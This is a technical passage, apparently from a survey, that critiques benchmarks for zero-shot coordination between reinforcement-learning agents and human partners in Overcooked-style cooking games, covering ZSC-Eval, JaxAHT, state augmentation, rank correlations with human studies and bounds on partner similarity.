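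These differences make it less likely that a test partner duplicates a training partner, but they do not rule it out. Selecting by best-response diversity changes which habits appear in the test, though HSP may still have trained with them. The restrictions mostly exclude odd partners, leaving the more ordinary ones that both generators can produce.

HSP may also have benefited from the training settings, because Wang and colleagues took most of the settings for every method from the HSP paper. If Yu and colleagues chose those settings to suit HSP, the other methods may have needed different ones.

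The existing results do not settle how much any of this matters. Wang and colleagues ranked five methods with several types of partner in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. HSP came second and first, respectively, with ZSC-Eval's partners, second and third with human proxies, and fourth in both with self-play agents. Similarity to ZSC-Eval's partners could explain this pattern, but so could a real ability to work with people's habits that self-play agents lack. In the human study, HSP came third in Coordination Ring and first in Counter Circuit.

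HSP and MEP differ mainly in the behaviour-preferring partners that HSP adds. In Overcooked, HSP has an average rank of 2.0 and MEP 2.4. In football, HSP scores 0.80 and MEP 0.78. These small gaps suggest that the extra partners did not give HSP a large unfair advantage, unless they also made it worse in other ways.

A direct test would divide the events into two groups. One HSP agent would train with partners that have preferences about onions and dishes, and another with partners that have preferences about pots and deliveries. Both would then play with new partners of each kind. Here are invented BR-Prox scores for such a test:

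| Ego agent | Partners with onion and dish preferences | Partners with pot and delivery preferences |
|---|---|---|
| HSP trained on onion and dish preferences | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| HSP trained on pot and delivery preferences | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| MEP | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The HSP agents average 0.79 with the kind of partner they trained with and 0.67 with the other kind, while MEP averages 0.65 with both. HSP's lead would fall from 0.14 to 0.02 once the partners' preferences no longer matched those in training, so most of it would come from that match. If HSP instead averaged 0.77 with the unfamiliar kind, most of its lead would come from skill that transfers to partners with new habits.

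This test would leave some overlap, because a cook that avoids pots may fetch more dishes. A stronger version would add partners from other sources, such as hand-written cooks and CoMeDi agents, and tune each method's settings separately.

Training with behaviour-preferring partners is legitimate, and it prepares HSP's agents well if deployment partners have such preferences. But HSP and the benchmark both assume that they do, so HSP's success in the benchmark cannot confirm that assumption.

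### *JaxAHT*'s benchmark

*JaxAHT* reduces two of these problems by tuning each method separately and fixing the amount of training. Researchers rarely do this because it takes a lot of computation. The library speeds up training considerably by running both the games and the learning on a graphics processor. On one processor, it trained 300 copies of an agent in 126 minutes, while the older code would have taken an estimated 202 hours.

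The benchmark in *JaxAHT* uses five tasks: Level-Based Foraging on two sizes of grid, the Cramped Room and Coordination Ring kitchens, and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks. *JaxAHT* first searched for good settings using separate validation partners. Each method that generates partners then had a total of 195 million time steps, or 390 million in Coordination Ring, to train both the partners and the ego agent. Methods that first build a population all used the same kind of ego agent, so differences between them should come from their partners. Results were measured over five seeds.

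No method was best on every task. ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each was the best on at least one task. COLE was often the weakest. FCP and TrajeDi did surprisingly well, given that researchers had developed several of the newer methods to overcome the limitations of these two. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computation less carefully. The search for settings supports this, because a method's score varied widely with its settings, and a newer method can easily look better than an older one if only the newer one is well tuned.

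Training and test partners may also overlap here. Both the test set and the validation set include CoMeDi agents, which may help the CoMeDi method, and self-play agents, which may help FCP. But overlap alone does not produce a high score, since BRDiv and LBRDiv also have their own partners in both sets and neither is among the three strongest methods. ROTATE has no partners of its own in either set. Caroline Wang, the contact author for *JaxAHT*, also led the work on ROTATE, though ROTATE went through the same tuning procedure as the other methods.

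The two benchmarks' results broadly agree for the methods they share. In ZSC-Eval's Overcooked settings, FCP and TrajeDi have almost equal average ranks and COLE ranks lower. *JaxAHT* also finds FCP and TrajeDi competitive and COLE weak. HSP and MEP, the top two methods in ZSC-Eval, are missing from *JaxAHT*'s comparison, while ROTATE and CoMeDi appear only in *JaxAHT*'s.

Even a confirmed ranking might not carry over to another game. MEP usually ranks above FCP in ZSC-Eval, but in Kang and colleagues' four-agent task, where agents must reach different destinations, FCP scored 236.3 in cross-play, compared with 127.6 for MEP and 130.8 for E3T. The partners also differed, since Kang and colleagues paired each agent with others trained by the same method.

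*JaxAHT* also tested whether an ego agent benefits from an explicit model of its partner. It compared plain PPO with LIAM, which learns a compact description of the partner from the game so far, and MeLIBA, which learns how to update its beliefs about a new partner. With the same training partners, MeLIBA clearly beat PPO in both Overcooked kitchens. The three methods were about equal in foraging, and both modelling methods did much worse than PPO in the small version of Hanabi. *JaxAHT* attributes MeLIBA's advantage in Overcooked to the game's roles, because the right action depends heavily on whether the partner carries onions or serves soup. All the agents have memory, so PPO may learn enough about its partner without a separate model when roles matter less.

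### The Button Game

Neither benchmark shows why an agent gets a low score. The agent may follow a convention that conflicts with its partner's, or it may be in a situation it has never seen. Gessler and colleagues use the Button Game to separate these causes.

Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Bob cannot see the animal, but he sees a light bulb come on and must guess which animal it was. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. The game chooses the bulb as follows:

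bulb number = 2 × button number + (0 for a cat, 1 for a dog)

If Alice presses button 3, bulb 6 means a cat and bulb 7 means a dog. If she presses button 5, the bulbs are 10 and 11. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat, so Bob can guess correctly with any Alice without agreeing on which button to use.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents separately. The agents in each pair succeeded together but failed with partners from other pairs. A Bob whose Alice always pressed button 3 learned what bulbs 6 and 7 meant, but not bulb 10. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

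The lever game produces the same pattern of scores for a different reason. More varied experience solves the Button Game, but in a single round of the lever game, a player cannot learn from any amount of experience which 1.0 lever a stranger will pull. A gap between self-play and cross-play scores therefore does not prove that conventions are the problem.

### Practising from strangers' positions

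Gessler and colleagues then tested which explanation fits Overcooked. They trained ten self-play agents in each of the original five kitchens, then trained ten more with *state augmentation*:

1. Let every agent play with every other agent.
2. Save every tenth position from these games.
3. Train each agent in self-play, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved position.
4. Repeat the whole process, for ten rounds in total.

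Two different agents never trained together, so they could not develop a shared convention through joint practice. They did practise from positions that arise when strangers meet. Both groups had the same number of training steps:

| Kitchen | Ordinary cross-play | Augmented cross-play | Ordinary gap | Augmented gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 0 | 1 |
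| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

The first two kitchens had almost no gap. In the other three, cross-play scores rose substantially after augmentation, and no pairing failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap comes from unfamiliar positions, and that the original Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

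The result for Forced Coordination supports them well. The evidence is weaker in Coordination Ring, where 60% of the gap remained, and in Counter Circuit, where 42% did. Comparing the gaps slightly understates the improvement, because self-play scores also rose. In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores rose from 45% to 74% of self-play scores. Conflicting conventions, such as which way to circle the kitchen, could still explain some of the remaining gap.

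The saved positions also came from games between the same agents that later met in the test. All ten agents practised from this one collection, which may have led them towards the same convention. For example, if most of the saved positions suit clockwise movement, all ten agents may learn to go clockwise, even though they never train together. The improvement might then come from a shared convention as well as from familiarity with more positions.

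A control experiment could check this. One group of ten agents would supply the starting positions, and each agent in a second group would train on a separate set of these positions, taken from different members of the first group. If the gaps shrank as much as before, familiarity would be the better explanation.

A tester can also investigate the cause of a single low score. When an ego agent and its partner get stuck, the tester replaces the partner with a copy of the ego agent and continues from the same position. If the two copies also fail, the position is probably unfamiliar to the ego agent. If they start delivering soup, the original partner's behaviour is a more likely cause.

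The criticism applies less directly to ZSC-Eval than to cross-play between seeds. Gessler and colleagues acknowledge that the original Overcooked can be a challenging test of ad hoc teamwork, because partners in that setting vary more in skill and strategy. ZSC-Eval's partners are designed to vary in this way. An agent that cannot cope with an unfamiliar counter full of dishes has a real weakness, whether or not it counts as a failure of coordination.

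### The case for hidden information

Gessler and colleagues argue that a better test should give each cook different information. In the original game, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has to tell the other anything. OvercookedV2 limits each cook's view and adds a sign showing which recipe to make. In the main tests, only one cook can see the sign, and the other has to help make the right soup. They lose 20 points for a wrong delivery.

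They designed three types of kitchen, each in a simple and a harder version. These are the average returns in the simple versions:

| Kitchen | How the recipe can become known | Self-play agents with themselves | Self-play agents in cross-play | With state augmentation | With other-play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | Pressing a button reveals it, at a cost | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
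| Test-Time Protocol Formation | A signal confirms each correct delivery | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demo Cook | The informed cook puts the right ingredient in a pot | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

The last four columns are all cross-play scores. In the first two kitchens, self-play agents scored below 0 with partners they had not trained with, which is worse than if every agent had stood still. They had learned private signals that new partners did not understand, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. State augmentation helped only a little, because seeing an onion on a counter in more positions does not reveal what a new partner means by it.

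Demo Cook is an exception. State augmentation reduced its gap from 138 to 54 (61%), about the same proportion as in the original Counter Circuit. In the harder version of Demo Cook, it reduced the gap only from 140 to 138. A kitchen therefore tests conventions only if it hides information that a cook cannot work out just by gaining more experience, and hiding the recipe does not by itself ensure this.

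*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains agents using information about what their partners attend to. It tests this method in the simple version of Demo Cook and leaves the other kitchens for future research. An improvement in the simple kitchen could come from better communication or from better handling of unfamiliar positions. A baseline of state-augmented agents would help distinguish the two.

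A limited view also does not guarantee that one cook has information the other cannot get. Gessler and colleagues point out that a cook who can walk over and look at a pot does not need a partner's help to learn what is in it. This caveat applies to the seven kitchens that Ni and colleagues tested with both full and limited views.

Self-play agents can fail with strangers even without hidden information. They fail in the lever game, which has none, and in Kang and colleagues' task, where agents can see the whole grid. Some of the gap in the grid task may also come from unfamiliar positions, because agents that saw a conflict developing could in principle change course. Kang and colleagues did not test state augmentation.

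### The case for harder kitchens and more recipes

Wang and colleagues looked for kitchens in which some methods score clearly higher than others. Scores differed little in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the cooks share few resources and even self-play agents performed well. They differed more in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, where both cooks use the same space and equipment.

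This largely matches what Gessler and colleagues found with a different method. Asymmetric Advantages had no gap between self-play and cross-play, and the gap in Forced Coordination almost disappeared after augmentation. The largest gaps remained in the two shared kitchens. *JaxAHT* left out Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination for the reason that Wang and colleagues give, but kept Cramped Room, where separately trained self-play agents already work well together. *JaxAHT*'s more varied partners still made both of its kitchens harder for the tested methods than foraging, so a kitchen's difficulty depends partly on the partners used.

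Wang and colleagues added two kitchens to increase the need for cooperation. In *Bothway Coordination*, the cooks work in separate areas and each has onions and pots, but only one side has the plates and the serving counter. The cooks can pass ingredients in both directions, which allows more ways of dividing the work than Forced Coordination does. In *Blocked Corridor*, a passage one cook wide joins the two sides, so the cooks must take turns or pass things over one of the many counters.

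Wang and colleagues also added recipes to three of the old kitchens. In two of these, cooks can use onions and tomatoes to make five kinds of soup. The differences between methods grew in all these new settings, and they recommend increasing task complexity as the first priority when designing a test.

Larger differences between agents on a harder task can reflect how well they learned to cook rather than how well they coordinate. Suppose agents X and Y earn 200 and 190 with their own training partners in a simple kitchen, but 200 and 100 in a complicated one. Y will then probably do worse than X with strangers in the complicated kitchen too, even if it is just as good at adapting. Reporting returns with training partners beside BR-Prox would show whether a kitchen mostly exposes differences in basic skill. This check is more important in ZSC-Eval because its training budgets are unequal.

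Gessler and colleagues also gave the old kitchens Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages a second ingredient, four recipes and a sign showing which recipe to make, and trained self-play agents that successfully followed the sign. They judge that these kitchens still pose only a limited coordination problem, because one cook can start the right soup and the other can copy it. They base this judgement on training results rather than cross-play.

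In one study, a sign shows which recipe to cook, and the cooks only need to find out which one it is. In the other, several soups are worth making, so the cooks must also agree on one, and a cook who adds an onion to a partner's tomatoes may spoil the soup the partner was making. Extra recipes test conventions most directly when the choices are about equally good and the cooks must commit before seeing what the other will do. If one recipe is clearly better or easy to recognise, extra recipes mainly test cooking skill.

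*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports cross-play in all five original kitchens but uses only Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit for its tests with people. A substantial gap remained after state augmentation only in these two kitchens, so they are the best of the five for detecting a conflict between conventions.

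## How well the scores predict coordination with unseen partners

A high benchmark score is useful to a designer only if the agent also does well with partners outside the benchmark. Wang and colleagues tested this in a trial with 145 people, who each played with seven agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The players, aged 18 to 35, came from a university platform, and 70 had played the original video game. They met the agents in random order and could tell them apart only by colour.

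Wang and colleagues then ranked five of the methods by their results with people, and compared this ranking with the rankings from three kinds of artificial partner:

| Kitchen | Partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | People | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | ZSC-Eval | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Human proxies | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
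| Counter Circuit | People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | ZSC-Eval | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | Human proxies | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| | Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods:

correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

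In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval's ranking differs from the human ranking only in the order of HSP and FCP, so the sum of d² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. In Counter Circuit, the two rankings are identical, so the correlation is 1.00.

### How much five ranks can show

Five methods have only 120 possible orders, so a random ranking can match the human one quite well by chance. One order matches it exactly and four differ by a single swap of neighbours, so 5 of the 120 orders have a correlation of at least 0.90. A two-sided test also counts equally strong negative correlations, which doubles the probability to 10/120, or about 0.08. For a correlation of 1.00, the two-sided probability is 2/120, or about 0.017.

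| Partners | Kitchen | Correlation with people | Exact two-sided p | Correlation without the self-play method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | Coordination Ring | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| ZSC-Eval | Counter Circuit | 1.00 | 0.017 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | Coordination Ring | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Human proxies | Counter Circuit | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | Coordination Ring | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
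| Self-play agents | Counter Circuit | 0.10 | 0.95 | −0.80 |

The last column leaves out the self-play method because it comes last in every ranking. Any reasonable test would probably show that it coordinates badly with unseen partners, so ranking it last is little evidence for a particular benchmark. With only four methods left, even a perfect match between two rankings has a p-value of 2/24, or about 0.08.

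These p-values compare each ranking with a random one, which is easy to beat. In this study, ZSC-Eval predicted results with people clearly better than self-play partners did, but only slightly better than human proxies did. ZSC-Eval and the proxies gave identical rankings in Coordination Ring. In Counter Circuit, the proxies swapped the positions of HSP and MEP, which people ranked first and third. ZSC-Eval's whole advantage over the proxies therefore comes from two methods in one kitchen, and one of them is HSP, whose training partners resemble ZSC-Eval's test partners.

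The human ranking is also uncertain. Suppose the difference between two agents' returns has a standard deviation of 60 points across players. With 145 players, the average difference has a standard error of 60/√145, or about 5 points, so two agents whose average returns differ by less than 10 points could easily switch order in a new sample. A rank correlation treats such a gap the same as a gap of 100 points.

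TrajeDi and E3T are in the benchmark but not in this comparison, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. Including them would have made the test more informative. With seven methods, a correlation of about 0.79 is enough for a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

### Predicting a ranking and predicting a return

Even a perfect ranking does not show how well an agent will do with people. Here are three agents with invented BR-Prox scores and two possible sets of human results:

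| Agent | BR-Prox | Return with people, case 1 | Return with people, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 150 | 150 |
| Y | 0.7 | 148 | 90 |
| Z | 0.6 | 146 | 30 |

The rank correlation is 1.00 in both cases. The designer could choose the cheapest agent in the first case, but doing so could be a serious mistake in the second.

BR-Prox cannot be converted directly into a return with people, because that would require the best-response return with each person. A tester could instead estimate the relationship from agents that people have already played with. If agents with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 earn 70, 90 and 130 with people, the points lie on the line:

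return with people = 200 × BR-Prox − 30

A new agent with a score of 0.7 should then earn 110. If it earns 95, the benchmark has ranked it correctly but the predicted return is 15 points too high. Repeating this for many agents and kitchens, always predicting results that were not used to fit the line, would measure how accurate the predictions are, which Wang and colleagues' rank correlations do not.

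Self-play scores are poor predictors of even how methods rank in cross-play. Kang and colleagues report self-play and cross-play returns for seven methods. From their figures, the rank correlation between the two is only 0.07 in Counter Circuit and 0.21 in Coordination Ring. In both kitchens, the basic self-play method, IPPO, came second in self-play and last in cross-play.

Kang and colleagues also tested the methods with human proxies and with 40 people, who played one-minute games without knowing which method they had been paired with. Their proposed method, state-blocked coordination, came first in all five kitchens with both the proxies and the people. But agents generally earned less with people than with other agents, so using cross-play returns to predict returns with people would have given estimates that were too high.

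### Results with a different family of partners

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, trained agents with one family of partners and tested them with another. Their agents are transformers, neural networks that can use a long record of past play. Algorithm Distillation (AD) learns from records of agents that gradually improved with a partner, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict an expert's action from examples of play. Both should be able to work out how a new partner behaves and adjust without further training.

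The training records came from games with 80 learned partners, which Jing and colleagues produced with FCP, BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi. The test partners were hand-written programs from four families, with five versions of each. Some could do most of the work alone, while others needed a lot of help. Each version played 100 games per kitchen. The kitchens came from OvercookedV2, which deducts points for wrong deliveries. For comparison, Jing and colleagues tested an agent that acts at random.

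Averaging their results over the six kitchens that the agents knew from training gives:

| Family of test partner | AD | DPT | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware, needs the most help | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Territory, stays in one area | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Assembly line, follows a set sequence | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Utility-greedy, needs the least help | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| **Average** | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

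The random agent ranks first with the recipe-aware partners and last with every other family. Its lead with the recipe-aware partners depends on one kitchen, where AD averaged −18.0 and the random agent 0.0. Without that kitchen, AD would be ahead with this family too.

The utility-greedy partners account for more than 80% of each agent's total, so they largely determine the overall average. In four of the six kitchens, these partners earned between 35 and 40 points even when paired with the random agent. Testing only with them might suggest that all three agents cooperate well, while testing only with the recipe-aware partners would suggest that none of them does.

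Jing and colleagues also tested AD and DPT with learned partners held out of training. The agents did moderately better than with the hand-written partners, but their returns still did not clearly improve as they played more games with the same partner, so the conclusion that they failed to adapt was the same for both families of partner.

Returns may be lower with hand-written partners because their style is unfamiliar or because some of them are less capable. Jing and colleagues report raw returns without dividing them by the best-response return, so their results do not establish which explanation is correct. BR-Prox would help to separate the two, although it would still depend on which families the tester included.

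### What closeness to a test partner guarantees

An agent may get different results with two partners that behave in nearly the same way. We can calculate how similar the partners must be to guarantee similar results.

Let p be a partner from the test and q a new one. At each step, we measure the difference between their action probabilities by *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If p passes an onion with probability 0.60 and otherwise waits, while q passes it with probability 0.58 and otherwise waits, the total variation is 0.02. Suppose it is never more than e, whatever has happened in the game so far. Then:

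1. Start one game with each partner from the same position, with the same ego agent, and use the same random numbers for everything except the partners' actions.
2. While the two games are identical, we can draw the partners' actions jointly so that they match with probability at least 1 − e.
3. Both games therefore stay identical for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H, which is at least 1 − H × e.
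4. Identical games have the same return. If the games diverge, their returns can differ by at most R, the gap between the highest and lowest possible returns.

This gives a limit on the difference in expected return:

|J(ego, p) − J(ego, q)| ≤ R × (1 − (1 − e)^H) ≤ H × e × R

An ordinary Overcooked game lasts 400 steps, so the limits are:

| Largest difference e | Simple limit, H × e × R | Tighter limit |
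|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4% of R | 4% of R |
| 0.001 | 40% of R | 33% of R |
| 0.0025 | 100% of R | 63% of R |
| 0.01 | 400% of R | 98% of R |

Once e reaches 0.0025, the simple limit is as large as the whole range of returns, so it rules nothing out. The tighter limit still allows the return to change by 63% of the range. Two partners can reach this value of e by acting differently only once in 400 steps on average.

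The tighter limit cannot be improved without knowing more about the game. For example, a game might give a reward of R after H steps, but end with no reward if the partner makes a mistake. A partner that never makes mistakes would earn R, while one that makes a mistake with probability e at each step would earn R × (1 − e)^H on average. The difference, R × (1 − (1 − e)^H), is exactly the tighter limit.

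BR-Prox is harder to guarantee than the return because the best-response return can change too. If any ego agent's return can change by at most B, so can the best-response return, and cooperative regret can therefore change by up to 2B. For example, suppose B is 10, and with the tested partner an ego agent earns 150 and the best response earns 200. BR-Prox is 0.75 with the tested partner, but with the new partner it could be anywhere from 140/210 = 0.67 to 160/190 = 0.84. In a 400-step game with returns from 0 to 250, the simple limit keeps B to 10 only if e is at most 0.0001.

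Few pairs of partners will be this similar. Jing and colleagues compared the actions their learned and hand-written partners would choose in the same situations, and the choices typically differed in more than half of them. ZSC-Eval's event counts also cannot show that two partners are this similar, because the counts can match even when the partners rarely choose the same action.

### Why agents can generalise better than the limit suggests

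The limit allows for one unusual action to ruin the entire game. In most kitchens, a cook who takes a wrong step can turn round and carry on. Let c be the largest change in expected later return that one different action can cause, assuming that the partner then goes back to acting like p. If we replace p with q one time step at a time, each replacement changes the expected return by at most e × c. Over the whole game:

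|J(ego, p) − J(ego, q)| ≤ H × e × c

Suppose a team earns 200 points in 400 steps, or half a point per step. If an unusual action wastes at most two steps, c is about 1. With e = 0.05, the return can then change by at most 400 × 0.05 × 1 = 20 points. The simple limit would be 4,000 points, which is useless when returns span only 200 points.

Other differences may not affect the return. A partner may wait on the left of a pot instead of the right, or act unusually only in situations that this ego agent never reaches. The ego agent may also notice the new behaviour and respond to it. It can therefore do well with a very different partner, but the tester has to measure the return because similarity alone does not guarantee a good result.

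The value of c can also be large. In a narrow corridor, for example, stepping forward at the wrong moment may block both cooks for the rest of the game if neither knows how to back out. The value is smaller for an ego agent that recovers easily from blocked positions, so its test results should carry over to a wider range of partners.

### Weighting partners by how often they occur

ZSC-Eval's objective gives every potential partner equal weight. Wang and colleagues argue that the variety of their test partners gives the toolkit a strong ability to approximate deployment partners, but variety does not show how common each habit is. If a designer knows that a share w_i of deployment partners resemble test partner i, a better estimate of the average score is:

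deployment score = Σ w_i × score_i

These weights can change which agent has the higher average score. In Jing and colleagues' results, AD beats the random agent by 1.8 points with utility-greedy partners and loses by 2.6 with recipe-aware ones. If the deployment partners came only from these two families, AD would have the higher average when fewer than about 41% were recipe-aware. With equal weights, the random agent would be slightly ahead.

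Unequal weights also make the estimate depend on fewer partners. The effective number of partners is 1/Σw_i², which equals 20 for 20 equally weighted partners. If one partner has half the weight and the other 19 share the rest equally, the effective number is only 3.8. The test is then similar to one with four equally weighted partners, and an error in the best-response estimate for the common partner can have a large effect on the result. A tester who expects one kind of partner to dominate should therefore include several versions of it.

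Weighting the test scores cannot account for partners unlike any in the test. Suppose the ego agent averages 0.8 with the kinds of partner in the test, but 30% of deployment partners are of some other kind. If its scores with those partners can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, its overall average could be anywhere from 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to 0.56 + 0.3 = 0.86.

Designers could estimate the weights from recorded games, for example by finding which test partner best predicts each person's actions. The recordings would have to come from games with a similar ego agent, because people change their behaviour to suit their team-mate. Someone who fetches dishes when the agent fills the pots may do something else when the agent fetches the dishes.

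Equal weighting may still be the right choice if the designer wants to protect unusual users. With frequency weights, an agent whose score drops from 0.9 to 0 with 1% of its partners loses only 0.009 from its average, even though it would be useless to those partners.

### Partners that change during a game

Most test partners follow a fixed policy, but people often change their plan halfway through a game. Li, Shi and colleagues developed an agent called TALENTS for this situation in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025). They train a network to summarise a stretch of a partner's behaviour in eight numbers, then group similar summaries into clusters. TALENTS trains with partners generated from each cluster and learns a suitable response to each.

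During a game with a new partner, every cluster predicts the partner's next action. TALENTS gives each cluster a weight, lowers the weights of clusters that predict badly, and plays the response to the cluster with the highest weight. It then mixes the weights slightly:

new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α / K

Here K is the number of clusters and α sets the amount of mixing. Without mixing, a cluster that has predicted well for a long time can stay ranked first long after the partner has changed.

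To test this, Li, Shi and colleagues swapped the partner halfway through a 2,400-step game for one with a different behaviour preference. The version without mixing failed to recognise the new partner and earned less than the full version in the second half.

Suppose there are two clusters, and the correct one's prediction error is lower by 1 at every step. Without mixing, the first cluster builds up an advantage of 1,200 before the swap. The second then needs another 1,200 steps to catch up, by which time the game is over. With the published settings, a learning rate of 0.2 and α = 0.4, the correct cluster has a weight of only about 0.57 before the swap, and the other overtakes it within two steps. The drawback of switching this quickly is that a couple of odd actions by an otherwise steady partner could also make the agent change its response.

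Li, Shi and colleagues state that when a partner uses a truly new strategy, TALENTS will do no worse than the best response to the closest strategy from training. Their mathematical result does not establish this, because it limits errors in predicting the partner's actions, not losses in return. For example, a new cook might act as predicted 99% of the time but block the serving counter whenever a soup is ready, so the team would deliver nothing.

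The swap test is a useful addition to a benchmark, but it replaces one fixed policy with another at a set time, while people may change gradually or in response to the ego agent. For instance, a person may stop fetching onions because the agent keeps fetching them first.

BR-Prox still works for a partner that changes policy during a game, as long as the best response plays with the same changing partner. A best response to only one of the partner's two policies is not suitable for the whole game. A response without memory may also be too weak, because it may be unable to detect which policy the partner is using.

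The length of the test matters when partners learn from one game to the next. Suppose agent A earns 120 in every game with a person. Agent B earns 80 in the first game, but as the person learns to work with it, its score rises by 20 each game until it levels off at 160. A is better over one game, the two tie over five, and B is better over ten, with an average of 140. A benchmark that resets the partner after each game would always favour A.

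The same problem affects ego agents that need several games to learn about a partner. Li, Shi and colleagues compared TALENTS with PACE, which earns a reward during training for identifying its partner. PACE averaged 313.3 points and TALENTS 605.9. They suggest that PACE did badly because it is designed to adapt over several games, while their test allowed only one. The result shows that TALENTS is better when partners play a single game, but not that it would stay ahead over many games.

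### Scores and human preferences

People may not prefer the agent with which they score highest. In an early example, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared a rule-based agent with one trained with other-play. The two earned similar scores with people, but the players clearly preferred the rule-based agent.

Newer studies in Overcooked found closer agreement. Wang and colleagues found that participants' rankings of the agents in each kitchen were consistent with the returns. However, the instructions asked participants to rank the agents by performance, and the score was on screen during each game. Participants also earned an extra 5 yuan for reaching 160 points with any agent in a kitchen. These conditions probably encouraged them to judge the agents by the score, so the agreement does not show which agent they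 would have chosen for other reasons.

Li, Shi and colleagues asked more specific questions in a study of 119 people recruited online. They assigned each person to one of three kitchens to play a four-minute game with each of three agents: TALENTS; a GAMMA agent, trained with partners from a generative model; and an ordinary best response to a training population. After each game, participants rated their workload, trust, coordination, satisfaction and the team's fluency. The analyses excluded some people for inactivity or wrong answers to trap questions. If Li, Shi and colleagues calculated degrees of freedom in the standard way, the reported values imply 86 participants for the scores and 64 for the ratings.

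TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and the ordinary best response. For fluency and trust ratings, the reported differences were significant only against the ordinary best response. The higher score than GAMMA therefore did not come with a clear improvement in these ratings, although a sample of this size could miss a modest one.

The scores in this study provide another check on artificial partners. Li, Shi and colleagues had tested the same three methods with 12 behaviour-preferring partners that they kept out of training. With these partners, TALENTS averaged 514 points over the three kitchens used in the human study, GAMMA 378 and the ordinary best response 334. These scores correctly predicted which agent would do best with people overall. But in Forced Coordination, one of the three kitchens, the ordinary best response earned 78.5 and TALENTS 56.6. Returns there were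 roughly a tenth of those in the other two kitchens, so this reversal hardly affects the average.

In their study with people, Kang and colleagues also asked players to rate from 1 to 7 how smoothly each game went, and counted collisions between the player and the agent. State-blocked coordination had the highest ratings and the fewest collisions per delivery, as well as the highest returns.

The number of collisions per delivery depends on the return, since an agent that doubles its deliveries while bumping into people just as often halves its rate. Collisions per minute would show more directly whether the agent gets in people's way. But this measure would still miss some complaints, because an agent can avoid every collision by doing all the cooking itself and leaving its partner with nothing to do.
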